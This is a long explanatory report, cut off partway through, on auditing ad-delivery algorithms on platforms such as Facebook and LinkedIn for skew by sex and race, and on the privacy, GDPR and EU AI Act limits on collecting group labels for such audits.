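# Auditing advertising systems for group fairness under privacy and data-minimisation limits

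## Why testing an ad system for fairness needs group data

Online advertising platforms such as Facebook, Google and LinkedIn let businesses pay to show ads to particular people. Some of these ads are for jobs, homes, loans or college courses, so the software that distributes them affects who hears about these opportunities. Many countries forbid employers, landlords and lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, known as protected attributes. A fairness audit of an ad system checks whether ads of this kind reach some protected groups less than others. The usual standard is group fairness, which requires similar outcomes across groups, so auditors compare groups rather than individuals.

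To compare how often women and men, or Black and white users, saw a job ad, somebody has to know or estimate which users belong to which group. A record or estimate of a user's group is called a group label. Privacy law and ordinary caution discourage companies from keeping group labels. Whether an audit could work without them depends on how an ad gets from the advertiser to a screen.

### How an ad reaches a person

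The advertiser chooses who may see an ad, which is called ad targeting, and the platform chooses which of those people actually see it, which is called ad delivery.

Public concern began with targeting. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities" (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019, *Discrimination through optimization*). In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by removing age, gender and ZIP code as targeting options for housing, employment and credit ads. This limited what advertisers could do, but the platform still controlled ad delivery.

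Delivery works by auction. Each time a user's screen has room for an ad, the platform compares all the ads whose targeting includes that user and shows the one with the highest score. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

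The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or apply. The quality score rates the ad's image and text. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's machine learning controls all three quantities, and the advertiser sees none of them.

Suppose an employer bids $10 per application, ignoring the quality score. If the platform predicts a 2% chance that one user will apply and a 1% chance for another, the ad scores 0.20 for the first and 0.10 for the second. A rival ad that scores 0.15 for both will lose the first auction and win the second, so only the first user will see the job ad. If the predictions are lower for women, perhaps because fewer women clicked on similar ads in the past, many women will never see the job ad, even though the employer excluded nobody.

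Auditors call this kind of uneven delivery skew, and prediction is only one of its causes. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) name two more in *Into the Unknown*. Competition among advertisers makes some groups more expensive to reach. Ads for science and technology careers, meant to be gender-neutral, went mostly to men because other advertisers had bid up the price of reaching women. Groups may also actually differ in how often they respond to ads, in which case even perfectly accurate predictions produce skew, and evening out delivery somewhat reduces the system's performance. Corpus and Koenecke studied a state agency's Google ads for small-business support. One campaign, set to maximise clicks, delivered 55% of its impressions (single showings of an ad) to users Google had labelled male, excluding users it could not label. An otherwise identical campaign, which sought follow-up clicks on the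 agency's website, delivered 48.6% to users labelled male. Nobody at the agency had asked for either result, and Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the reason for the difference.

### Removing protected attributes from the inputs

A seemingly simple remedy is to withhold users' sex from the software, which should then be unable to sort by sex, so nobody would need to collect that data to check. Facebook applied this idea at full scale under the 2019 settlement. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people uploaded by an advertiser, such as its customers, and found other Facebook users who resembled them. For housing, employment and credit ads, Facebook replaced this tool with Special Ad Audiences, whose algorithm ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code and the "interested in" field of a profile.

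Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made a difference. They built source lists from public voter records, which give each voter's sex and age and, in North Carolina, race. They gave the same list to both tools, ran the same bland ad to each resulting audience, and checked Facebook's report of who saw it. When the list contained only women, the people who saw the ad were 96.1% women with the ordinary tool and 91.2% women with the attribute-blind tool. When the list contained only men, they were over 99% men with the ordinary tool and over 95% with the attribute-blind tool. The results for age followed the same pattern.

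Facebook reports no racial breakdown, so the researchers measured racial skew indirectly. They used Facebook's audience-size estimates to work out how much of two large voter lists, one Black and one white, fell inside each new audience. The attribute-blind audience built from 10,000 Black voters contained 62.3% of the large Black list and 12.3% of the white one. The figures for the ordinary tool were 61.0% and 16.0%, so the blind tool did no better in this single comparison. Over twenty repeats with fresh source lists, the blind tool's skew was slightly smaller than the ordinary tool's. Most people in these audiences were on neither voter list, and the researchers treat the racial result as only suggestive. The results for sex and age are much firmer.

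The researchers also simulated an employer seeking people similar to its current staff, using Facebook employees as the source list. The blind tool delivered a generic job ad to an audience that was 88% men, compared with 54% when the source list was random Americans.

Sapiezynski and colleagues did not think Facebook had built the tool badly or broken its agreement. The tool still used online behaviour, which correlates with sex, age and race. Many weak correlates can together predict sex well, even if no single input does. An inspector who had read the tool's list of inputs would have passed it. The researchers found the failure only because they knew the sex, age and race of the people they had entered into the tool and could compare them with the people it selected.

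They also sent different job ads to one roughly balanced Special Ad audience. Ads for supermarket jobs reached an audience that was 72% women, while ads for jobs in artificial intelligence reached one that was 66% men, so a fair audience list does not guarantee fair delivery.

### The paired-ads test

Suppose a job ad reaches an audience that is 65% men. The platform's predictions may be the cause, but perhaps more men were online that day, or a cosmetics company was outbidding other advertisers to reach women. An outsider cannot tell which, because the auction is hidden from them.

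The paired-ads test controls for who is online and for competition from rival advertisers. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective, and varies only the content. If the platform took no account of content, the two ads should reach similar audiences. A gap between the percentages of men they reach reveals skew from content, but if both reach 60% men, the test shows no such skew even though neither audience is balanced.

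Ali and colleagues established the method on Facebook, running hundreds of ads for just over $8,500. They first varied only the budget. The same ad, with the same target audience, was shown to a group over 55% male at very low daily budgets and under 45% male at high ones, presumably because women cost more to reach. They then fixed the budget and varied the content. An ad for bodybuilding went to over 75% men on average and one for cosmetics to over 90% women, although the targeting mentioned neither sex.

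To test whether Facebook was simply responding to users' clicks, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square but the image data remained in the file. Facebook delivered the invisible pictures much as it delivered the visible ones. In the run aimed at all American users, men made up about 60% of the audience for the masculine images and about 45% for the feminine ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so software must have classified the images and steered the ads accordingly.

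Ali and colleagues targeted ads for eleven kinds of work at the same audience, using five images for each. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black. Ali and colleagues caution that the results from these ads do not describe job or housing ads in general, but they show that delivery alone can produce large skew.

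A platform could argue that its software had correctly worked out who was qualified to fell trees. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this by pairing jobs that need the same skills at employers whose workforces differ by sex. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers are male, while more than half of those at Instacart, a grocery service, are women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant difference that matched the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, eight of nine runs showed no significant difference, and the ninth was barely significant. When the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to apply, the gap narrowed but mostly persisted. The advertiser's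 choice of objective may therefore explain part of the skew, but clearly not all of it.

Three years later, the same authors tested college ads for racial skew. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) paired for-profit colleges, where Black students make up 25% of enrolment nationally, with public colleges, where they make up 14%. With neutral pictures, the for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Pictures from the colleges' real ads widened the gap, in one pair from 7 percentage points to 11. Meta had by then introduced a system to correct skew, but only for housing, employment and credit ads.

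The arithmetic behind these findings is short. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each ad's viewers who belong to a group, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of viewers, and s the group's share of both audiences combined, the test statistic is

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

and a large Z means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The numbers of viewers come straight from the platform's report. The shares require somebody to know the group of each viewer, or at least to have a good proxy for it.

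### Measuring skew inside the platform

A paired-ads test shows that content changes delivery, but it does not measure how far the people who saw a particular ad differed from those who could have seen it. A platform needs such a measure to correct its own delivery. The 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice supplied one, which Imana, Shen and colleagues set out in full. This report calls it delivery variance.

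The starting point is the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and who received at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the previous thirty days. For each group g, the eligible share E(g) is the group's share of all the ad impressions that this audience received in those thirty days. People who use the platform heavily therefore count for more. The actual audience is the set of eligible people who saw the ad at least once, and the delivered share D(g) is the group's share of that ad's impressions. Then

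Delivery variance = ½ × Σ |E(g) − D(g)|

where the sum runs over all the groups. (Statisticians call this total variation distance; it has nothing to do with the ordinary statistical variance.)

For example, an ad might have eligible shares of 0.5 for men and 0.5 for women, but delivered shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Both gaps are 0.1, so they sum to 0.2, and half of that is 0.1. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, the platform would have to move 100 of them from women to men to match the eligible shares. The sum is halved because each moved impression narrows both gaps.

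With more than two groups, an auditor needs to see each group's shares, because the delivery variance alone does not show which groups were under-served. Suppose the eligible shares are 0.15 Black, 0.20 Hispanic, 0.55 white and 0.10 other, and the delivered shares are 0.10, 0.18, 0.62 and 0.10. The delivery variance is 0.07, but it would also be 0.07 if the ad had over-served Black users by 7 points at the expense of white users.

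Computing the formula requires group data. Each E(g) and each D(g) is a fraction with a group's impressions as the numerator. The overall total can't replace these group counts, because an ad with 1,000 impressions has the same total whether men received 400 of them or 500. The formula needs very little other data. For two groups, four counts are enough, and none of them includes a name. But someone must still sort individual people into groups before the counts can be added up, and that step creates the privacy problem.

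### Data minimisation and the dangers of group labels

Data minimisation limits personal data to what a stated purpose needs. It is a principle of European Union data protection law, and it makes sense elsewhere too. It permits group labels only when the stated purpose needs them. Measuring ad delivery by sex justifies counts by sex, but it does not justify recording religion or keeping a label in an advertising profile after the count is finished.

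The first danger is exposing which group an individual belongs to. This can happen when someone steals a file of names and ethnic origins, but published statistics can also reveal it. If one report covers a set of users and a second covers the same set minus one person, subtraction reveals that person's group. Platforms try to prevent this by hiding small numbers, but a crude safeguard can fail to protect users and still hinder an audit. LinkedIn refused to state audience sizes below 300, and Imana and colleagues got past the limit in their job-ad audit by combining queries and subtracting the answers. LinkedIn also withheld the location of impressions in any county with only a couple of them. Since the researchers were using county as a proxy for sex, they lost between 31% and 44% of the impressions they examined in detail.

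Group labels also carry a risk of reuse, because a label that lets an auditor count Black users would let an advertiser target or avoid them. The "ethnic affinities" of 2016 show that this risk is real. Corpus and Koenecke point out that platforms infer demographics from browsing because it is profitable, though the results may later be useful for fairness audits. They argue that labelling people takes away some of their control over how a company classifies them, but that leaving skew alone means some people hear less about opportunities.

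Labels can also be wrong. Corpus and Koenecke cite earlier work that found the demographic labels sold by data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, to be less accurate than a coin flip. Random errors that are equally common for men and women make a system look fairer than it is. In the earlier example, the ad's delivered shares were 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. If one label in five is wrong for each group, the labelled share of men becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.44. The eligible shares stay at 0.5, so the measured delivery variance falls from 0.1 to 0.06. Missing labels also distort an audit, because they are not missing at random. According to research that Corpus and Koenecke review, the people Google cannot label by gender are more likely to be poor or non-binary. An audit that drops them leaves out people who may most need its protection.

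### What platforms already hold

How serious these dangers are depends on the attribute. Platforms often already have users' sex and age, because users enter them at sign-up or the platform infers them to sell advertising. Facebook asks users for their gender and gives any advertiser a breakdown of an ad's delivery by age, gender and location. Google sorts users into male, female and unknown. LinkedIn, however, gave advertisers no breakdown by age or gender at the time of the 2021 audit. Still, an audit by sex or age can often use data that exists for other reasons.

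Platforms usually have no reliable record of race, religion or disability for most users. Facebook profiles had a field for religious views in 2019, but only some people fill in such a field, so it cannot describe a whole audience. When Meta measures delivery variance, it estimates its American users' race from surname and ZIP code rather than asking them. For attributes like these, an auditor has to create or borrow sensitive information that the platform may never have held.

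Global Witness, a campaign group, advertised real job vacancies on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures, and found that ads for mechanics went mainly to men and ads for teachers mainly to women. On 18 February 2025, as CNN's Carlotta Dotto reported, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the outside test was enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the French watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October about how the algorithm treats men and women, and that Meta rejected it.

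Berty Bannor is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation that brought the complaints. In an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, she said the test had also found differences by age, though the Dutch institute did not find age discrimination. She suspected that race and migrant background played a part too, but she could not show it because the test results covered only sex and age.

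## Deciding whether to collect group data at all

Bannor could not check her suspicion about race because Facebook does not report the data she needed. One answer is to collect such data. American civil-rights groups have pressed for this, while European digital-rights and disability groups have resisted a law that makes collection easier. Even so, the two sides agree on much.

### The case for collection

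A woman who never sees a job ad does not know that she missed it, so she cannot complain. People can detect skew only by counting viewers across a whole campaign. The Leadership Conference's *Letter to Ambassador Rice on Civil Rights and AI*, which a coalition of American civil-rights groups sent to the White House in October 2021, calls the collection of demographic data "essential for documenting persistent inequality and discrimination".

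Counts by group can also lead to a remedy. According to Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2025), Ali and colleagues' findings on job and housing ads became a starting point for the US Department of Justice's lawsuit against Meta. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build a system to correct skew. Regulators could not base a discrimination claim on some earlier studies because those studies had not separated the platform's choices from the effects of the ad market.

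Putting data minimisation first can make it hard to assess fairness, as it has in the US federal government. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, found that major agencies do not collect demographic data and that the Privacy Act of 1974 may forbid them to link it to their records. When an executive order required agencies to assess whether their programmes were equitable, 21 of 25 reported substantial data problems, according to the researchers' policy brief, *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (2023). Minimisation also did not stop officials from labelling people. Until 2022, the Department of Agriculture filled gaps in its race data by "visual observation", which meant guessing people's race from their appearance.

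Companies face similar obstacles. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or on the rules for using demographic data. In video calls of 60 to 75 minutes, the researchers asked them to describe successful and unsuccessful attempts to use such data to look for bias. Most worked for technology companies, and about 80% were based in the United States. Only two came from advertising technology, both in legal or policy jobs. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the study cannot show how common each obstacle is across the industry, but it is better evidence of how requests for data fail inside a company.

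Almost every participant described limited access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly all the companies that gathered their own data had users' gender and age, and they often used this information to test for bias. Few participants had data on race unless they worked in employment, health care or, occasionally, finance, so most did not test for racial bias. One participant from a social media company said that people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

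Privacy was a common reason for refusal. Legal and privacy teams tended to follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even though most participants worked in the US. They asked whether the need to measure bias outweighed users' privacy concerns, and many requests went no further than that question. Andrus and colleagues do not think the GDPR prohibits this kind of collection, but it makes refusal the cautious choice.

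Lawyers also worried that if a company found discrimination and had no plan to fix it, it would have produced evidence against itself. One manager said the lawyers weighed the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or surface in a lawsuit. Some participants said it was often easier not to collect the data or draw attention to possible discrimination.

When a company says it doesn't collect group data for privacy reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether privacy is the real motive. The interviews show that a company can benefit from leaving discrimination unmeasured, though not that any company cited privacy in bad faith. To reduce the uncertainty, Logan Koepke and Harlan Yu of Upturn, an American non-profit, ask the government in *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Comments on Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights* to give companies clear guidance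 on collecting or inferring demographic data to combat discrimination.

### The case against collection

Andrus and colleagues did not conclude that companies should simply collect more demographic data. McKane Andrus, the study's lead author, later co-wrote *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022), a long account of the dangers. Andrus and Villeneuve think fairness researchers have paid too little attention to what happens to the people who supply demographic data, though they do not argue that it should never be used.

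Andrus and Villeneuve's most serious concern is surveillance. A fairness programme collects more information about groups that governments and companies already watch closely, and some of it may reach the state. They point to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Sensitive data about some members of a group can also expose others who never shared anything. People respond to surveillance by withholding information. Far fewer users of Grindr, a gay dating app, disclosed their HIV status there after learning that it had passed this information to analytics firms.

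Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2019, the US government developed a tool to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and to guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic, although nobody had gathered the data for that purpose. For group labels collected for an audit, the obvious second use is ad targeting.

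The choice of categories also affects what an audit can detect. Estimates based on census data can only use the census's few racial groups, so they combine Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders and hide the poorer communities among them. People may also identify with one race but be perceived as another, and an audit that records only self-identified race can miss discrimination based on perceived race. Software that guesses gender from appearance often misclassifies transgender and non-binary people. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer people. As Andrus and colleagues note, five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 combinations, and most audits would have very few people in many of them.

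Andrus and Villeneuve also worry about who decides what counts as unfair. Insurers used statistics about group risk to defend charging some groups more, and called this "actuarial fairness". A platform that knew its users' race could measure skew in housing ads, but it could likewise defend that skew by showing that some groups click on the ads less and arguing that its delivery was merely accurate.

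Finally, people may hand over sensitive information without benefiting from it. Some participants in the interview study had found that a product failed a particular group, but the policy team then asked why they were testing for that at all. Several had to shelve such work. Measurement was more useful where somebody could act on the results. At one health-care organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of material in Spanish, which they would have missed if they had discarded the language data.

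### The European dispute of 2026

These arguments came up again when the EU amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The amendment, dated 27 July 2026 in IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widens the permission to use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, opposed the change in June with Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others. Their joint paper, *The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), warns that using sensitive data will become normal in AI development when it should be exceptional. The groups do not think pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, protects people well enough, because advanced AI tools can easily re-identify them. They also say regulators will struggle to detect misuse in systems outside the Act's high-risk class, which are exempt from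 most of its requirements.

The European Disability Forum objects that organisations could use people's data without consent and would often decide for themselves whether they needed it. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, it says a ban on reuse is not enough if nobody checks, and that the change "risks turning inclusion into extraction". Its examples include recordings of sign language and of people with atypical speech, which companies could use to improve products without paying the people who supplied them. That concern applies less to an ad audit, which needs only a group label for each person and a count. The concern about companies judging their own needs applies fully. But platforms rarely record disability, so without a new source of data nobody can measure whether job ads reach disabled people less often.

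Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, are more favourable than the Forum suggests when it cites them as fellow critics. In a March 2026 statement, they "generally endorse" a wider legal basis but want to keep the strict limits on its use. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens (2026), the Dutch institute that ruled against Meta, sent the statement to the Dutch Senate. The networks distinguish between collecting sensitive data to develop a system and collecting it to audit one afterwards, and an audit of ad delivery is the second kind. They want any collection tied to a concrete duty to prevent discrimination.

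Access Now, which signed the EDRi paper, also signed a letter asking the US Congress to let researchers test platforms for discrimination and to give people rights over their data (Lawyers' Committee's *Civil Rights, Civil Liberties and Consumer Groups Urge Congress*). Those demands are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about who would hold the data and whether anyone could stop them from misusing it.

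### Proposals that keep labels away from the platform

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns sought a compromise in *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (2017). According to Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, they proposed trusted third parties, shared knowledge and exploratory analysis.

A trusted third party could hold the sensitive data and test the system for discrimination on the company's behalf. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* suggests that a national statistics office could do this and share only the results. The company would then learn whether an ad under-served a group without learning who belonged to it. Somebody must still collect the group labels, however, and Andrus and colleagues warn that the third party would then face the hard questions of which groups to examine and what to do about the results. The company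 may feel less pressure to answer those questions itself.

Veale and Binns imagined organisations sharing knowledge through online platforms where they would record the problems they had found. These platforms could be open, like Wikipedia, or run by a gatekeeper such as a charity or a regulator. A small ad network that read about Facebook's skewed delivery of job ads would know what to look for in its own system. But its predictions and advertisers differ from Facebook's, so it still would not know whether it had the same problem.

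Exploratory analysis means looking for patterns in data that has no group labels. Suppose an algorithm groups users by behaviour and one cluster almost never sees ads for engineering jobs. That would be a good reason to investigate, but without labels nobody could tell whether the cluster was mostly women or mostly retired people. One participant in the interview study used no data at all. They worked with a client's staff to diagram how discrimination could enter a system, then told the client where to look.

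Andrus and Villeneuve would go further and let the people described by the data govern it, through cooperatives or trusts that decide which categories to use and which tests to allow. They acknowledge that poorer people might be the most likely to sell their data, and that companies have little reason to deal with such bodies unless somebody compels them.

### A test of necessity

Before collecting group data, an auditor should write down who will act if the audit finds skew, and what they will do. A regulator might open a case, the platform might adjust its delivery, or an employer might change the campaign's objective or advertise elsewhere. If nobody would do anything differently, collecting the data creates a privacy risk with no benefit.

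CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate* reports that EU data protection authorities want to limit this kind of processing to cases where the risk of harm from bias is demonstrably serious. Applied too literally, this standard would be circular, because the auditor may need the data to demonstrate the harm. Complaints, findings from similar systems and rough proxies can provide enough evidence to justify further investigation.

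The auditor should then ask whether something less intrusive would answer the question. Data the platform already holds is the obvious candidate, since using it creates no new label, but its categories may not fit. One social media company in the interview study used the gender categories "male", "female", "custom" and "unknown", and "unknown" covered both users who had declined to answer and users who had never filled in the field.

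Auditors can inspect the targeting options without any personal data. This would have revealed the "ethnic affinities" that ProPublica found in 2016, but it doesn't show what the platform does after the advertiser has chosen an audience.

An auditor could also create two test accounts that differed only in their stated sex, use them in the same way and compare the ads they received. A consistent difference would be strong evidence that the platform used that field, but finding none would prove little, because platforms also learn from behaviour, as Facebook's Special Ad Audiences did. The auditor could give the accounts different browsing histories, but deciding how a typical woman browses would mean relying on either stereotypes or data from real women.

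Synthetic data replaces the records of real people with invented records that preserve the patterns in the originals. In the European Disability Forum's example, a 35-year-old electrician called Anna becomes a 36-year-old plumber called Betty. The Forum notes that synthetic data may reproduce the biases and gaps in the original data. If the original records did not include race, the synthetic ones cannot show how race relates to behaviour. A platform could run invented users through its prediction software, but this would not reproduce a live auction, in which rival advertisers compete to show ads to real people.

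If none of these will do, the auditor must ask whether new labels would be good enough. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), a study of algorithmic hiring, found that people open to sharing data gave more weight to fairness, while privacy-minded people focused on the risks. An appeal to fairness may therefore mostly persuade people who would have answered anyway, and the sample could miss the people with the most to fear.

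### Two audits, two answers

An audit of whether Facebook shows ads for mechanics' jobs mainly to men, for example, could change a decision, since the Dutch institute ruled against Meta on evidence of this kind. Facebook's own report of who saw each ad is enough for a paired-ads test, so the auditor doesn't need to label anyone. The auditor would need to collect new data only if the question concerns people the existing categories leave out, such as non-binary users.

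In 2021, LinkedIn did not give advertisers a gender breakdown of who saw their ads, but according to Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, it infers users' gender from their first names. Releasing counts based on those inferences would be less intrusive than collecting new data.

An audit of whether housing ads reach Black users less than white users could also change a decision, as the Justice Department's case against Meta showed. But Facebook provides no breakdown by race, and test accounts have no race field to vary. To create synthetic users, auditors would need an original dataset labelled by race.

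The auditor could start by comparing ad delivery in mostly Black and mostly white ZIP codes, without labelling anyone by race. Participants in the interview study treated such proxies as a rough signal, and a large gap would justify further work. A small gap would not show that delivery is fair, because the platform could show the ad only to white residents of a mixed ZIP code without changing the area's total.

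So the racial audit probably needs group labels, either obtained from another source or estimated, but it does not need a race field in every user's profile. A one-off test can use labels for a limited sample, kept outside the advertising system and deleted after the count. A platform that wants to correct its delivery continuously keeps needing labels or estimates, so it has more to justify.

The answers differ because Facebook already holds data on sex but not on race, and because creating a record of race carries greater risks. Neither reason makes racial skew less harmful. Yet one product manager in the interview study said their company prioritised gender because it could "do something about that", whereas it was not allowed to collect other demographic data. If auditors test only for skew in the groups they already have data on, a platform can avoid a racial audit by never recording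 race. When an auditor decides against collecting race labels, or cannot get them, the published findings should list race as untested.

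## What the law permits in the European Union and the United States

An audit for racial skew usually needs group labels that the platform does not have. Whether anyone may lawfully create them depends on where the users live. European Union law bans the use of data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies, and an exception for bias testing took effect in July 2026. In the United States, companies other than lenders are mostly free to collect or estimate race, but the federal government now puts little pressure on them to look for skew.

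### What the GDPR restricts

The GDPR covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. The company needs a lawful basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. It must also obey the data-minimisation rule, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the stated purpose. Adequacy matters as much as the limit, because collecting labels too sparse or inaccurate to reveal skew would intrude on people without helping the audit.

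A related rule, purpose limitation, stops a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. If Facebook asked Dutch users about their ethnic origin for an audit, it could not pass the answers to the software that selects ads.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade-union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company that relies on an exception also needs an ordinary lawful basis. Explicit consent is one exception. Another allows processing for a substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it.

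Sex and age are not on the list, and the GDPR does not explain why. The list comes from older instruments, including a 1981 Council of Europe convention that singled out racial origin, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life and criminal convictions. The drafters presumably had in mind information that governments and employers had used to persecute people, whereas sex and age appear on almost every official form.

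EU equality law protects some characteristics, including sex and age, that are not special categories of data under Article 9 of the GDPR. A platform can therefore usually test for sex discrimination with data it already holds, relying on its legitimate interest in avoiding discrimination. It needs an exception to the Article 9 ban to test for discrimination by ethnic origin or religion. It also needs one for most disabilities, because information about them counts as health data.

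### Why an estimate counts as sensitive data

Under the case law of the Court of Justice of the EU, a platform that guesses users' ethnic origin from their surnames and addresses would find it hard to argue that it holds no data on ethnic origin.

The main ruling on inferred sensitive data from the Court of Justice of the European Union is case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and required a state ethics commission to publish the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. The declarations did not mention sexual orientation, but a reader could often deduce it from the partner's name. The court held that publishing the name amounted to processing special category data because it could indirectly reveal sexual orientation.

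In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the ban applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

Suppose an auditor's software gives a user in Rotterdam a 70% probability of having a Moroccan background. Under these rulings, that estimate is almost certainly special category data, even if it is wrong and the user's family comes from Tunisia. Adding up the probabilities for 10,000 users might give an estimate of 2,300 people with a Moroccan background. That total is not personal data if nobody can trace it to individuals, but the auditor had to process 10,000 sensitive estimates to reach it.

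Read literally, the court's reasoning could make any list of surnames special category data. Comparing ad delivery across districts with different populations is legally safer, because it does not assign anyone an ethnic origin. But a racial audit will often need more than district totals, so the auditor has to find an exception that allows the use of special category data. Explicit consent works for a group of volunteers, but a platform cannot count on getting it from a whole audience.

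### Article 4a of the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added an exception for bias testing to the AI Act as Article 4a. The original Act's version was narrower and applied only to providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops an AI system or puts its name on one, while a deployer uses it. In a recital, part of its explanatory preamble, the *Digital Omnibus* describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. This ties Article 4a to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. All the GDPR's other rules still apply, including the need for an ordinary lawful basis.

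Article 4a has two paragraphs, and which one applies depends mainly on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on employment covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". Annex III does not mention housing ads. It covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not software that decides who sees a credit card ad.

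Even for job ads, the word "intended" leaves some doubt about whether the Act's list covers Meta's delivery system. Meta could argue that it built the system to place ads of every kind. A regulator could reply that Meta invites employers to advertise vacancies and has a separate category for their ads. Meta could not easily use the Act's exemption for listed systems that pose little risk, which excludes systems that profile people.

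Paragraph 1 allows providers of high-risk systems to process special category data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct the biases that Article 10 of the AI Act requires them to look for. These include biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs become its later inputs. Ad delivery works this way, because clicks on past ads are used to make later predictions.

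Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a system. An audit of live delivery measures who saw the ads, and skew there can also come from rival advertisers' bids, so paragraph 1 may not fully cover such an audit. But a platform that runs its own delivery system is probably both its provider and its deployer, in which case it could rely on paragraph 2.

Paragraph 2 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, and to both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It would cover a test of housing ads. The processing must again be strictly necessary, and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The paragraph explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such an obligation under Article 10, but the duties for systems listed in Annex III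 begin only on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide to the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until then, providers may use Article 4a to prepare.

Anyone who relies on either paragraph must meet six conditions, lettered (a) to (f).

Condition (a) requires that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not be used to detect and correct the bias effectively. An auditor of racial skew in housing ads has a good case, since synthetic users cannot take part in a live auction. The case is weaker if nobody has first compared ad delivery across districts. Because the alternatives must be effective, an auditor does not have to accept a method that would miss the skew.

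Under condition (b), the company must place technical limits on reuse and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. A written policy against reuse is not enough. The company could, for example, store the labels on a system that the ad-selection software cannot query.

Under condition (c), only authorised staff may see the data, they must keep it confidential, and the company must document their access.

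Condition (d) forbids access by other parties and causes the most difficulty for outside audits.

Condition (e) requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This suits a single test, but a platform that monitors delivery continuously will find it harder to say when it has corrected the bias, because new ads and new users can bring the skew back. The platform could keep the group totals from each round, delete the individual labels and justify each new set of labels separately.

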